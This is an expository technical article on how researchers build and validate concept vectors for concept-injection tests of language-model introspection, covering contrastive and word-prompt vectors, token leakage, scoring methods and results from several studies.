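# Building Concept Vectors for Tests That Ask a Language Model to Name What Was Injected

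## How an injection test with a known answer works

Concept injection tests what a language model can report about its own internal state. A researcher takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that stands for some concept, such as bread, adds it to the numbers the model computes as it runs, and asks the model what the concept is. Some researchers instead ask a second model, which they have trained to describe the first model's internal states. Either way, the researcher chose the concept, so they can check the reply against it. Research on the internals of language models rarely allows this check, because there is usually no independent record of what a given internal state means.

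The method comes from activation steering, in which researchers add the same kind of vector to change how a model behaves. To use it as a test, researchers need a vector whose meaning they already know, which they can build in several ways.

### Where the vector goes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. At every position, a transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a vector of numbers, from a few hundred in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a running sum. The sum starts with the embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the sum and adds the result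 back in. Every layer includes attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, so the vector at the end of a prompt can contain information about much earlier words. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

The values in the residual stream at some layer and position are one example of what researchers call activations. Since the layers communicate by adding to the stream, an experimenter can add to it too:

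h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, v is the concept vector, and α is a number that sets the strength. The later layers process the altered stream as usual. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. This is why a single addition halfway through a model can still change the words it outputs. The size of the addition also depends on the length of v, so an α of 4 means little by itself.

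### One trial

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) set out the protocol that later studies have mostly adapted. The experiments used Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt opens with a message from an interpretability researcher, who explains that certain patterns in the model's neural activity correspond to concepts and that these patterns can be injected as "thoughts". The researcher adds that half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and the other half will be controls. The prompt then supplies "Ok." as the model's reply and, for trial 1, asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

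To test the word "bread", the experimenter first records a vector for it at the layer where it will be injected. The injection starts at the blank line before "Trial 1", so it doesn't affect how the model processes the explanation, and continues through the question and every token of the reply. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, using strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and words drawn at random from a list of 50, including dust, lightning, poetry and amphitheaters. A control trial uses the same prompt without an injection.

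Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded each reply by answering separate yes-or-no questions. A trial succeeded only if the grader answered yes to two of them, whether the reply was coherent and whether it affirmed an injected thought and then identified it correctly. A trial failed if the model said the word before claiming to have noticed something, because it could have worked out the answer from its own output. For example, one reply under the "amphitheaters" vector began by denying any injection, referred to "my typical amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer. The grader accepted a closely related concept in place of the exact word.

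Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best setting, which was strength 2 at a layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. It never claimed an injection in 100 control trials. With 50 trials per setting, 20% is about ten replies, with a standard error of close to six percentage points. Because this was the highest score across the layers and strengths tested, a fresh run at the same setting would probably score somewhat lower. The control result is stronger evidence, since zero false alarms in 100 trials makes a true false-alarm rate much above 3% unlikely.

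The model usually failed, and the kind of failure varied with injection strength. At low strengths it mostly denied that anything was there, though the denial sometimes showed the vector's influence. With the "ocean" vector, for example, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths the concept dominated the reply. With "dust" injected, the model described a speck of dust as though it could see one.

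A vector might also push the model towards saying yes to anything. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors during twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no rise in yes answers. Random vectors triggered some reports, but only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in 9 of 100 trials. These controls do not show how the model succeeds, and Lindsey acknowledges that the mechanism could be shallow and narrowly specialised.

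### Detection, naming and forced naming

The 20% figure runs two abilities together. Detection is reporting that something was there, whatever it was. Naming is saying correctly which concept it was, and many papers call this identification. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study mainly of the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, separates them with four conditional probabilities:

| Rate | Formula |
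|---|---|
| False positives | P(detect ∣ no injection) |
| Detection | P(detect ∣ injection) |
| Naming, when the model answers freely | P(detect and name ∣ injection) |
| Forced naming | P(name ∣ prefill and injection) |

A prefill is an opening that the experimenter writes for the model's answer and that the model has to continue. Here it is "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". This opening already includes a report of detection, so the test measures only the name the model gives. Lindsey's main number belongs in the third row, with the extra rule about word order.

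The free naming rate is a poor guide to a vector's quality because it also depends on how readily the model reports anything. At strength 2, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections and both detected and named 4.6%. After the researchers removed a refusal-related direction from its activations, those rates rose to 63.8% and 24.1%, and false positives rose from none to 7.3%. The free naming rate rose about fivefold with the same vectors, but the share of detected injections that the model also named fell from about 43% to about 38%. Forced naming is therefore the fairer measure for comparing vectors.

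A model can also detect injections far more often than it names the injected concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) applied the test to models that take images as well as text. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61% of concept injections, 9% of random injections and none on trials without an injection, but it named the concept on only 3.3% of trials. Part of the gap may be due to the scoring, which required an exact match, whereas a judge might accept closely related answers. Gemma 3 27B named concepts much more often in the same study. Its naming rate was zero when the vector was injected at layer 21, reached 16% by layer 29 and peaked at 38% at layer 37, about 60% of the way through the model's layers.

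*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also provides evidence from inside the model that detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on largely separate mechanisms. Detection was highest when the vector was injected in the middle layers, while forced naming kept improving towards the late layers. Resetting a group of internal components to the values they have without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, but forced naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

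*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives an example of forced naming in Mamba-3 and Nemotron, models built at least partly on a recurrent design instead of the transformer's attention. The experimenters injected "lightning" and supplied the start of the model's answer, up to the opening quotation mark before the concept's name. Both models ranked "lightning" first among all possible next tokens. Without the injection, it ranked 18,967th in one model and 25,338th in the other. Across the full set of words, the right token ranked first in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron. The paper notes that these results don't show that the models notice an intervention unprompted, since the evaluator wrote the "yes" in the supplied answer.

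When the start of the answer is prefilled, the model has to complete it with some word, even if nothing was injected. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* ran a version of this test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the most likely completion without an injection was "elephant". A forced-naming score therefore needs a baseline that measures how often the model gives the right word with nothing injected.

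### Why naming depends on the vector

Naming the concept is less surprising than noticing the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* observes that if a researcher adds a "bread" direction to a late layer, the model can unsurprisingly output "bread". Lindsey likewise argues that once a model has noticed an injection, it needs nothing special to name the concept, because steered models talk about the injected concept anyway. In his thought experiment, someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever drives it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as it might without the stimulation, and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The model doesn't need to recognise anything about its state before it says that word. Forced naming deliberately creates almost exactly this situation.

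*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) defines causal bypassing as an intervention making a model's report true by a route that does not pass through the state the report describes. Morris and Plunkett judged naming "highly susceptible" to it. Detection at first seemed safe to them because a vector for capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of having received an injection. After a commenter suggested that a model inclined to talk about the ocean might say yes so that it could do so, they added a note conceding that detection might be susceptible too. Lindsey tried a prompt that invites the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detects nothing, so that it could talk about the ocean without saying yes. Opus 4.1 still scored 18% over 50 trials. This weakens the commenter's explanation for detection, but naming is still susceptible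 because the content of v can supply the answer directly.

Two vectors may both deserve the label "bread" but differ in whether they supply the word itself. One may mainly make the model more likely to output the token "bread", in which case the injection has already given it the answer. Another may represent flour, ovens and sandwiches without favouring any particular word, so the model has to get from the meaning to the word.

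So far the reader, the model that has to name what was injected, has been the injected model itself, answering questions about its own altered state. The alternative is a trained reader, and there are two main designs. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained two models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

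With any of these readers, marking the answers assumes that the experimenter knows what the vector means. Lindsey acknowledges as a limitation that the vectors "may carry other meanings for the model besides the one we intend." In another of his experiments, he reversed the sign of the concept vectors, which removes the assumption because nobody knows what the opposite of a bread vector stands for. At strength 4, the model noticed the reversed vectors about as well as the originals. But the names it gave for both reversed and random vectors, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern, and there was no known answer to mark them against.

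### Surface-token leakage

The extra content in a concept vector most likely to spoil a naming test is the word's own token. This is called surface-token leakage, and it lets the reader output the word without reading the concept. It takes two forms because the residual stream holds different information at different depths. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that at the first layer, the stream encodes little more than the token at that position. By the last layer, it encodes a prediction of the next token. A comment on *interpreting GPT* describes the layers as managing a tradeoff between the two.

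A vector can contain a trace of a word from the prompt, or a push towards a word the model is about to output. If "bread" was in the prompt, attention heads may have carried its identity forward to the position where the experimenter recorded the vector. A push can arise if "bread" was already a likely part of the answer at that position. The push can produce a correct name with little help, especially in a late layer with a prefilled answer that stops where a noun belongs. A trace needs one more step, in which the model copies the word from its context into its output, as language models do whenever they quote. Trained readers raise a related concern, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion. A reader that has learned to predict the tokens around an activation may simply rewrite the nearby text.

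The quickest check for leakage is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a vector from an earlier layer as if it came from the end of the model, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If "bread" tops the list for a bread vector, the vector pushes towards saying the word. The absence of "bread" from the list is weaker evidence that the vector doesn't. The lens works reasonably well in late layers but less well in earlier ones, where the model may store the same information in a different form. It also detects the push better than the trace. Elhage and colleagues warn against treating the unembedding as the embedding run backwards, because the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding tends to encode which token follows which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". A vector with a strong trace of "Barack" could therefore show "Obama" at the top of the list.

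Researchers commonly make concept vectors in three ways, which affect how much of the word itself gets into the vector. A contrastive mean difference is the average activation on prompts that have some property minus the average on matched prompts that lack it. These prompts need not name the concept. A word-prompt vector, the kind used in the 20% result, is the activation on a prompt that names the word, such as "Tell me about bread", minus the average activation for other words. A sparse autoencoder feature is one of many directions that a separate network learns so that it can reconstruct each activation from only a few of them. Someone then has to work out what the feature represents.

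## Vectors from the difference between two sets of prompts

Researchers call the prompts that have the property positive and those that lack it negative, so the formula for a contrastive mean difference is:

v = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations)

Whatever the two sets share appears in both averages, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. A toy example shows the arithmetic with three labelled axes: the format of the prompt, the concept, and the token for the concept's name. Real activations have far more dimensions, and none of them is labelled.

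| | Format | Concept | Word token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mean | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative mean | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The subtraction completely removes the format, which had the largest values. The word stays because only the positive prompts contain it. Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine between this difference and the concept axis is 3/√(3² + 2²), or about 0.83. Even with a cosine this high, the word accounts for 4/13 of the vector's squared length, about 31%.

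If the positive prompts evoke the concept without naming it, their mean becomes (5, 3, 0). The difference is then (0, 3, 0), and its cosine with the concept axis is 1. In a real model, the difference may still contain some of the word. Leaving "bread" out of a prompt about dough rising in an oven removes the trace of the word, but the activations just before the reply may still push the model toward outputting it.

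### Choices the formula leaves open

The formula doesn't fix how many prompts to use, which layer and token position to record from, or what belongs in the negative set.

With a single pair of prompts, every accidental difference between them goes into the vector. More pairs help with some of these differences but not with others. The difference in pair i can be written as

dᵢ = c + s + eᵢ

where c is the concept, s is any side difference that all the pairs share, and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to pair i. Averaging over n independent pairs shrinks the last part roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred pairs cut it to about a tenth. The shared part s doesn't shrink at all. If every positive prompt is a complaint and every negative prompt is a greeting, ten thousand pairs will still give a vector with "complaint" in it.

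The choice of layer affects both the recording and the injection. Lindsey used the same layer for both, so, as he notes, a layer can do well either because the model represents concepts clearly there or because of how later layers process the injected vector.

The token position affects what information the vector holds. At the last token before the reply, the activation reflects what the model is about to do with the prompt. An average over a whole text reflects the text's subject and style, as well as every token in it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) pools the tokens of all the responses in a set before averaging, so a 300-token response gets three times the weight of a 100-token one.

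A negative set is well matched if it differs from the positive set only in the concept. Hiramatsu and colleagues try to improve the match after recording the activations. They pair each positive activation with the most similar negative activation in the same batch and subtract one from the other. They reason that an activation contains information about both the current token and its context, so subtracting a similar activation should leave mainly the difference in context. This should work well for common words such as "the", which occur in both sets, but probably less well for the concept's own name, which may have no counterpart among the negatives.

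### Lindsey's hand-picked pairs

The first examples in Lindsey's study used the simplest version of the method, with one pair of prompts per concept. For the "all caps" vector, he recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt with text in capitals and subtracted those on a control prompt. He took both sets of activations at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. When he injected the vector, Opus 4.1 immediately reported what appeared to be an injected thought, connected it with loudness or shouting, and described it as "overly intense". Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishment, since he can verify only that the model noticed an injection and identified its subject.

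He obtained similar results with pairs for "shutdown" and "appreciation", where the model also claimed an emotional response to the injection. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* describes another pair, for "betrayal", made of two very similar sentences that differ in whether a person keeps a friend's secret. Opus 4.1 replied that it was experiencing "something that feels like an intrusive thought about 'betrayal'". Sentences like these can convey betrayal without using the word, in which case the model had to work out the name from the meaning.

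Lindsey calls these examples "intentionally cherry-picked". He chose the prompt pairs and injection strengths but not the replies, which he sampled at temperature 0, where the model always outputs its most likely next token. He also says that such examples weren't especially hard to find, and that the model seemed best at noticing abstract concepts like these, particularly ones with some emotional charge. The examples show that Opus 4.1 can name a concept from a contrastive vector, but not how often it does. Transformer gives the 20% success rate right after the betrayal reply, although that figure comes from tests of the word-prompt vectors.

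Lindsey stopped using contrastive pairs for the large runs because prompts that invoke a concept indirectly are hard to control. Different models may represent different concepts in response to the same prompt, and at different token positions. At the colon after the sentence about the secret, for example, one model might represent betrayal and another gossip. If the second model answered "gossip", a grader would mark the answer wrong even though the model had correctly identified the concept in its own vector. A prompt that names the word makes the intended concept much more certain, but it also puts the word into the vector.

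### What else survives the subtraction

The difference can contain more than the word. Hiramatsu and colleagues argue that mean differences typically combine several concepts and stylistic features in one direction. In one of their experiments, the positive set contains biomedical questions and answers, and the negative set contains general instructions and replies. Subtraction should remove the assistant habits that both sets share, but it leaves any consistent difference in phrasing or layout along with the medical topic.

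Their second contrast uses unsafe and safe exchanges. They found that the "unsafe" vector contained components related to refusing requests, and that removing these components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. In a naming test, a reader given this vector might answer "refusal". An experimenter who had labelled the vector "unsafe" would mark that answer wrong, even though refusal is part of what was injected.

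A difference in length between the two sets can also survive the subtraction, even when the text they share is identical. Suppose every prompt starts with the same 50-token header, followed by 150 tokens in the positive set and 50 in the negative set. If the researcher averages over all the tokens in each prompt, the header makes up a quarter of each positive average and half of each negative one. The subtraction then leaves minus a quarter of the header's average activation in the vector. Reading a single token avoids this problem, but that token's activation may still contain information about how much text came before it.

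Another leftover comes from multiple-choice prompts. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each pair consisted of the same two-option question with a different answer letter at the end. The positive prompt ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and the negative prompt with the other letter, and the activation came from the letter's own position. The tokens at that position are therefore always different. If option A shows the behaviour in a fraction p of the questions, and a and b stand for the contributions of the two letters, the letter part of the difference is

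[pa + (1 − p)b] − [(1 − p)a + pb] = (2p − 1)(a − b)

The vector keeps none of the difference between "A" and "B" when each letter is the matching answer half the time. It keeps 40% of the difference when A is the matching answer 70% of the time (p = 0.7), and all of it when A is always the matching answer. A reader that reported "the letter A" would then be correctly describing part of what the vector contains.

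In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) deliberately used a vector that mixes emotion, topic and instruction wording, because the psychology task it replaced mixes them too. In that task, participants wrote about a time they had felt grateful or, for comparison, about their morning routine. Fan averaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations over the writing instructions and the participants' texts for each condition, then subtracted one mean from the other. Fan injected the result in place of the writing task when the model answered questionnaires in the roles of 100 survey respondents.

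A simple classifier trained to tell the two sets apart scored 100% on held-out examples at every layer from 10 to 23, so its accuracy didn't help in choosing a layer. Since the sets contained different instructions, a classifier could reach that score without detecting gratitude. Even so, the simulated respondents reported more of the target emotion as the vector's strength increased, and at a strength of about 2.7 the effect matched that of the writing task. The expected steering effect is therefore weak evidence that a vector contains only the intended concept.

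Fan also reversed the vectors, which shows how much the negative set contributes to the meaning. In a second experiment, the positive texts described having no control over a situation and the negative texts described being in control. Injecting the reversed vector raised the respondents' reported sense of control, with a standardised effect of 0.45. The reversed gratitude vector had no reliable effect on any measure. Its negative texts were about a morning routine, so there is no reason to expect the reversed vector to represent ingratitude.

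### Nine concepts in Qwen

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a larger-scale naming test with contrastive vectors. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model specialised for programming. The nine concepts were cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. Each positive prompt asked the model to talk about one concept, as in "Please talk about bread." The negative prompt was "Please talk about anything." Both prompts in a pair continued with the same opening of a reply, which varied from pair to pair. Every positive prompt includes the concept's name, so the vectors may well encode that word even though they come from contrasts.

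They are also not plain mean differences. The software centres the two activations in each pair on their midpoint and then finds the first principal component, the direction along which the centred activations spread out most. If u is a direction of length 1 and d̄ is the mean of the pair differences dᵢ, the method picks the u that maximises

average of (u·dᵢ)² = (u·d̄)² + variance of (u·dᵢ)

The first term on the right is largest along the mean difference. The second is large along any direction in which the differences vary widely between pairs, even if they average to zero. Suppose that two pairs have differences of (3, 4) and (3, −4), where the first axis is concept and the second is style. Their mean difference is (3, 0), which lies along the concept axis, but their principal component lies along the style axis because 4² is greater than 3². When the differences are similar across pairs,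 the two methods give almost the same direction.

Steering suggests that these vectors do contain the intended concepts. vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier blog post on the same line of experiments, reports leaving the "cat" and "bread" vectors on while the model answered a question about its thoughts. The model talked about adorable cats with the "cat" vector and fluffy bread with the "bread" vector.

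Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the vector into layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer model, but only while it processed the first message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector and asked about it in a second message. The injection could still affect the model's answer through the cache, which stores results from earlier tokens for attention heads to read. To test naming, the researchers listed the nine concepts and a "no injection" option in shuffled order and asked for the number of the right one. They excluded "no injection" when computing the scores, which makes this a form of forced naming. Simply making the token "bread" more likely can't produce the right answer, because the answer is a digit and the digit for bread changes with the order of the list.

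The researchers scored the answers by mutual information, which measures how much an answer reduces the uncertainty about which concept they had injected:

I = H(answer) − H(answer ∣ injected concept)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The mutual information, I, would be zero if the answers were unrelated to the injected concept, and log₂(9), or about 3.17 bits, if they were always right. It was 0.61 bits with the basic prompt and 1.05 bits when the prompt included a document that explained how earlier internal states can influence later ones in a transformer and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This is equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely concepts to about six with the basic prompt and to just over four with the document. The document also raised the probability of answering "yes" when a concept had been injected from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false positive rate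 rose from 0.2% to 0.8%.

Both mutual information figures come from applying the logit lens at layer 62. In the last two layers the information drops sharply, so less of it reaches the model's actual output. The 1.05 bits are also very unevenly spread over the concepts:

| Injected concept | Chosen when injected | Average over all nine injections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
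| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 1.9 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

The second column averages about 30%, against 11% for random guessing. Most of that 30% comes from programming and truth, which together made up three-quarters of all the model's answers and which it also favoured when the researchers had injected something else. Love is better evidence that the model was reading the vector, because the model chose it eight times as often when it was injected as it did on average. The model chose death less often when it was injected than it did on average.

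Mutual information can be high even when the names are wrong. If a model answered "truth" to every love vector and "love" to every truth vector, we could always tell from its answers which concept was injected, but every name would be wrong. High mutual information therefore shows that the answers contain information about the concept, but not that the model can name it.

Cats and bread are the most concrete of the nine concepts and the easiest to name in one word, yet the model almost never picked them. The vectors don't seem to be at fault, since the same recipe made the model talk about cats and bread when the injection stayed on. The model could also detect both injections. In the blog post, with the explanatory document in the prompt, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 53%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 20%. The model did hardly better at naming the concept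 without a list. After a prefilled answer that stopped just before the concept's name, the probability of "cat" peaked at about 0.5% across the layers examined. The tokens whose probability rose most were mainly words such as "inject", "concept" and "thought". The injection had covered a long document about injected thoughts, and vgel.me suggests that the model may have had trouble separating the injected concept from that text.

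The prompt strongly affected how well the model named concepts. Among 24 combinations of wording and background document, the best reached 1.66 bits. It asked in poetic language whether anything was "echoing" and included a passage on the history of introspection in psychology. With that prompt the model identified death 89% of the time, though it never identified cats or bread. Detection was at chance in the same condition, so a prompt can help a model name concepts without helping it detect injections. Two larger models did no better at naming, reaching at most 0.92 bits for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.19 bits for Qwen2.5-72B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that nine hand-picked concepts are not a systematic sample, and that the shuffled list can't rule out a simpler explanation, in which the injected representation persists and the model matches it to an entry on the list.

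### When there is no single right word

A list of options makes scoring easy, but it also gives the model the answer. Without a list, someone has to decide which answers count, and this is harder for many contrastive vectors than for a vector built from the word "bread". Lindsey's prompt described the injected thought as being about "a specific word", but text in capitals isn't a word. "Shouting" and "loudness" are both reasonable answers, and an exact match with "all caps" would reject them. For the sentences about the friend's secret, "disloyalty" or "a broken promise" would describe the difference about as well as "betrayal".

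A judge therefore has to accept paraphrases, so the score depends on how loosely it matches replies to concepts. This is a bigger problem for emotional and abstract concepts because many of them are close in meaning. A model that often gives a vague answer such as "a strong feeling" could be marked correct for appreciation, betrayal and fear without telling them apart. Researchers can measure this by giving the judge the same replies with the concept labels shuffled. If the judge still accepts 15% of them, a naming rate of 20% means much less than if it accepted only 1%.

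Shuffling the labels doesn't help when a label is incomplete. Fan's gratitude vector contains the feeling, the subject of people helping one another, and the wording of a request to write about it. A reader that answered "instructions for a writing exercise" would accurately describe part of the vector, but a judge given only the label "gratitude" would mark the answer wrong.

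## Vectors from a prompt that names the word

A word-prompt vector avoids much of this labelling trouble, because the researcher starts from a single word and puts it in the prompt. Lindsey made one for each of his 50 test words in four steps:

1. Insert the word, in lowercase, into "Tell me about {word}." and give this to the model as a user's message, followed by the label that opens the assistant's turn.
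2. Record the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply, as Lindsey did for his contrastive pairs.
3. Do the same for 100 baseline words, such as desks, gondolas, honey and justice, and average the results.
4. Subtract this average from the activation for the test word.

He then injected the vector at the layer where he had recorded it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used the same method, also with 100 baseline words, to make vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B.

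The recipe became standard largely because it is uniform and takes little compute. Every word gets the same prompt, so the researcher can't favour a concept by finding an especially good pair of sentences for it. Adding a word requires only one more run of the model on a short prompt. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injections and needed about 30 minutes per model to extract vectors for 500 concepts and the baseline. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, made vectors for 821 words in each of two very large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

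Lindsey describes the recipe as simple and effective across models, where "effective" means that steering a model strongly enough with the vector produces responses influenced by the word. Fan's mixed gratitude vector would also meet that standard.

### What the baseline removes

The activation for "Tell me about bread." can be thought of as a sum of three parts. This is a simplification, since a model need not combine them by addition:

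h(bread) = shared + type(bread) + own(bread)

The shared part comes from the request and the chat format. The type part is what bread has in common with similar words, such as other foods or physical objects, and the last part belongs to bread alone. Subtracting the baseline average gives

v(bread) = [type(bread) − average type] + [own(bread) − average own]

where the averages are over the baseline words. The shared part cancels. The average of 100 unrelated words' own parts should be only about a tenth as long as a single word's, and it is the same in every vector of the study. The activation for bread, however, comes from a single prompt, so anything odd about how the model processes that prompt stays in the vector at full size.

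The part of the vector that reflects the word's type cancels only if the baseline words are of the same type as the test word. Lindsey's baseline mixes objects with landscapes and abstractions such as courage and poverty. Rivera and Africa used 152 words for household objects and other common things. After their baseline is subtracted, a vector for "justice" keeps most of the difference between abstract nouns and words for objects. A reader could use that difference to narrow down the answer without identifying "justice".

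Some baselines include the test word itself. Rivera and Africa's list contains "apple" and "hammer", which are also among the concepts they trained on. This does little harm. If the list has n words, then

h(word) − average of all n = ((n − 1)/n) × [h(word) − average of the others]

Including the word in the average doesn't change the vector's direction, and with 152 words it shortens the vector by less than 1%. A short list is more of a problem. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) subtracts the average over eight concepts, so apart from its overall length, each vector is its own concept's vector minus a seventh of each of the other seven.

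Both papers link this recipe to "contrastive activation addition" (CAA), and Rivera and Africa call it that. The name is misleading here because Rimsky and colleagues, whose paper has the term in its title, used matched pairs of opposite answers. "Tell me about desks" is not the opposite of "Tell me about bread" in that sense. Results for one kind of CAA vector may therefore not hold for the other.

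### What the last position before the reply contains

At the last token before the reply, the model is about to produce an answer that could well begin with "Bread is". The activation there could contain the topic of bread, a trace of the word in the question, preparation to output the word, and the style of an encyclopedia entry. The style should mostly cancel because the baseline prompts ask for the same kind of answer. The other parts differ from word to word, so they remain after the subtraction.

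Lindsey notes that he recorded the vectors where the model is "about to talk about that concept". He says this when explaining an experiment that provides some evidence of a plan. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the answer an accident. If he injected the bread vector while the model read the sentence, it more often accepted "bread" as intentional. Injecting the vector after the answer had no similar effect.

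The vector therefore seems able to substitute for an earlier intention to say the word. But a vector that contains only the topic might do the same if the model merely checks whether its answer fits what it was representing before. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the model, and the layer that worked best in the main injection test, about two-thirds of the way through, was not effective here.

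If the vector were mostly a plan to say the word, the model should say it whenever it has to supply a word of its own. *Did I See It or Think It?* tested this with vectors from the same prompt and 50 baseline words. When asked about injected thoughts, Gemma 3 27B detected the injection and gave the exact word in 31.3% of trials. When asked for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind, with no mention of injections, it gave the word in only 3.3% of trials under the same injection. A general push to say the word can't easily explain this gap. The same recipe can have quite different effects in other models, though. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.7% when asked about injected thoughts and 21.3% when asked for the first word, so the vectors did push the word into its output, but it rarely reported an injection.

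In another experiment relevant to the trace of the word, Lindsey injected a vector while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. At moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could often give a word related to the injection and also copy the sentence exactly, without mistaking the injected word for part of the text. This result doesn't rule out a trace, because the model may copy text using information from earlier layers, which the injection doesn't reach.

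The vectors also match the model's activations when it isn't about to output the word. Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence. Its activations resembled the "aquariums" vector more than vectors for other words, though this resemblance disappeared by the last layer. This suggests that the vector contains more than preparation to output the word next. The result still doesn't distinguish the topic from a trace of the word in the prompt, because the instruction contained "aquariums".

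Taken together, these experiments make a mixture likely, but they don't measure how much each part contributes.

### Reading from a different token

Moving the recording by a single token can change a vector's effect considerably. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, built vectors from the four formatting tokens that come just before the reply in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested 512 concepts in five classes and measured how many they could steer the model towards:

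| Token | Fears | Moods | Average of five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the speaker label | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the speaker label | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break, the last token before the reply | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |

The word-prompt recipe would use the line break token in this model. That token works very well for moods and badly for fears, while a token three places earlier works fairly well for both. These vectors came from prompts with and without an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and the test measured steering, so the percentages don't directly measure how well a model names injected words. They do show that using the last position affects how well the vectors steer. The kind of token in that position also varies between models. *Creating Steering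 Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that chat formats differ in how many tokens they add, which can change the best position for extracting a vector.

Some researchers record the activation at the word itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses the prompt "tell me something about {noun}" and takes the activation at the noun, averaging over its tokens if there are several. It then subtracts the average over all the nouns. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) uses "Here is a word: bread" in the same way, with 99 baseline words.

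Attention heads in these models can't read from later positions, so the activation at "bread" can't reflect the reply label that comes after it. In late layers, it should mainly reflect what is likely to follow "bread" in the question, such as a full stop. A vector from this position should therefore contain more information about the word just read and less about outputting it. This is an inference from how transformers work, and testing it would require a naming experiment with vectors from both positions for the same words.

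Rubin and colleagues injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had been altered. They did not ask it to name what was injected, and a model can find the altered sentence without knowing what the vector means. Their best result with OLMo 3 32B, 89.6% correct, combines trials with word vectors and trials with random vectors.

### The geometry of 500 word vectors

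*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examined its 500 vectors at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B, where each vector is a list of 5,376 numbers. The average cosine between two of them was 0.032. Subtracting the baseline would produce an average near zero anyway, so this figure doesn't show that each concept had its own direction, unrelated to the rest. If the baseline had been the average of the 500 words themselves, the vectors would have added up to exactly zero, and pairs pointing the same way would have been balanced by pairs pointing in opposite ways. The small positive average mainly indicates that the separate baseline words were fairly typical of the test words.

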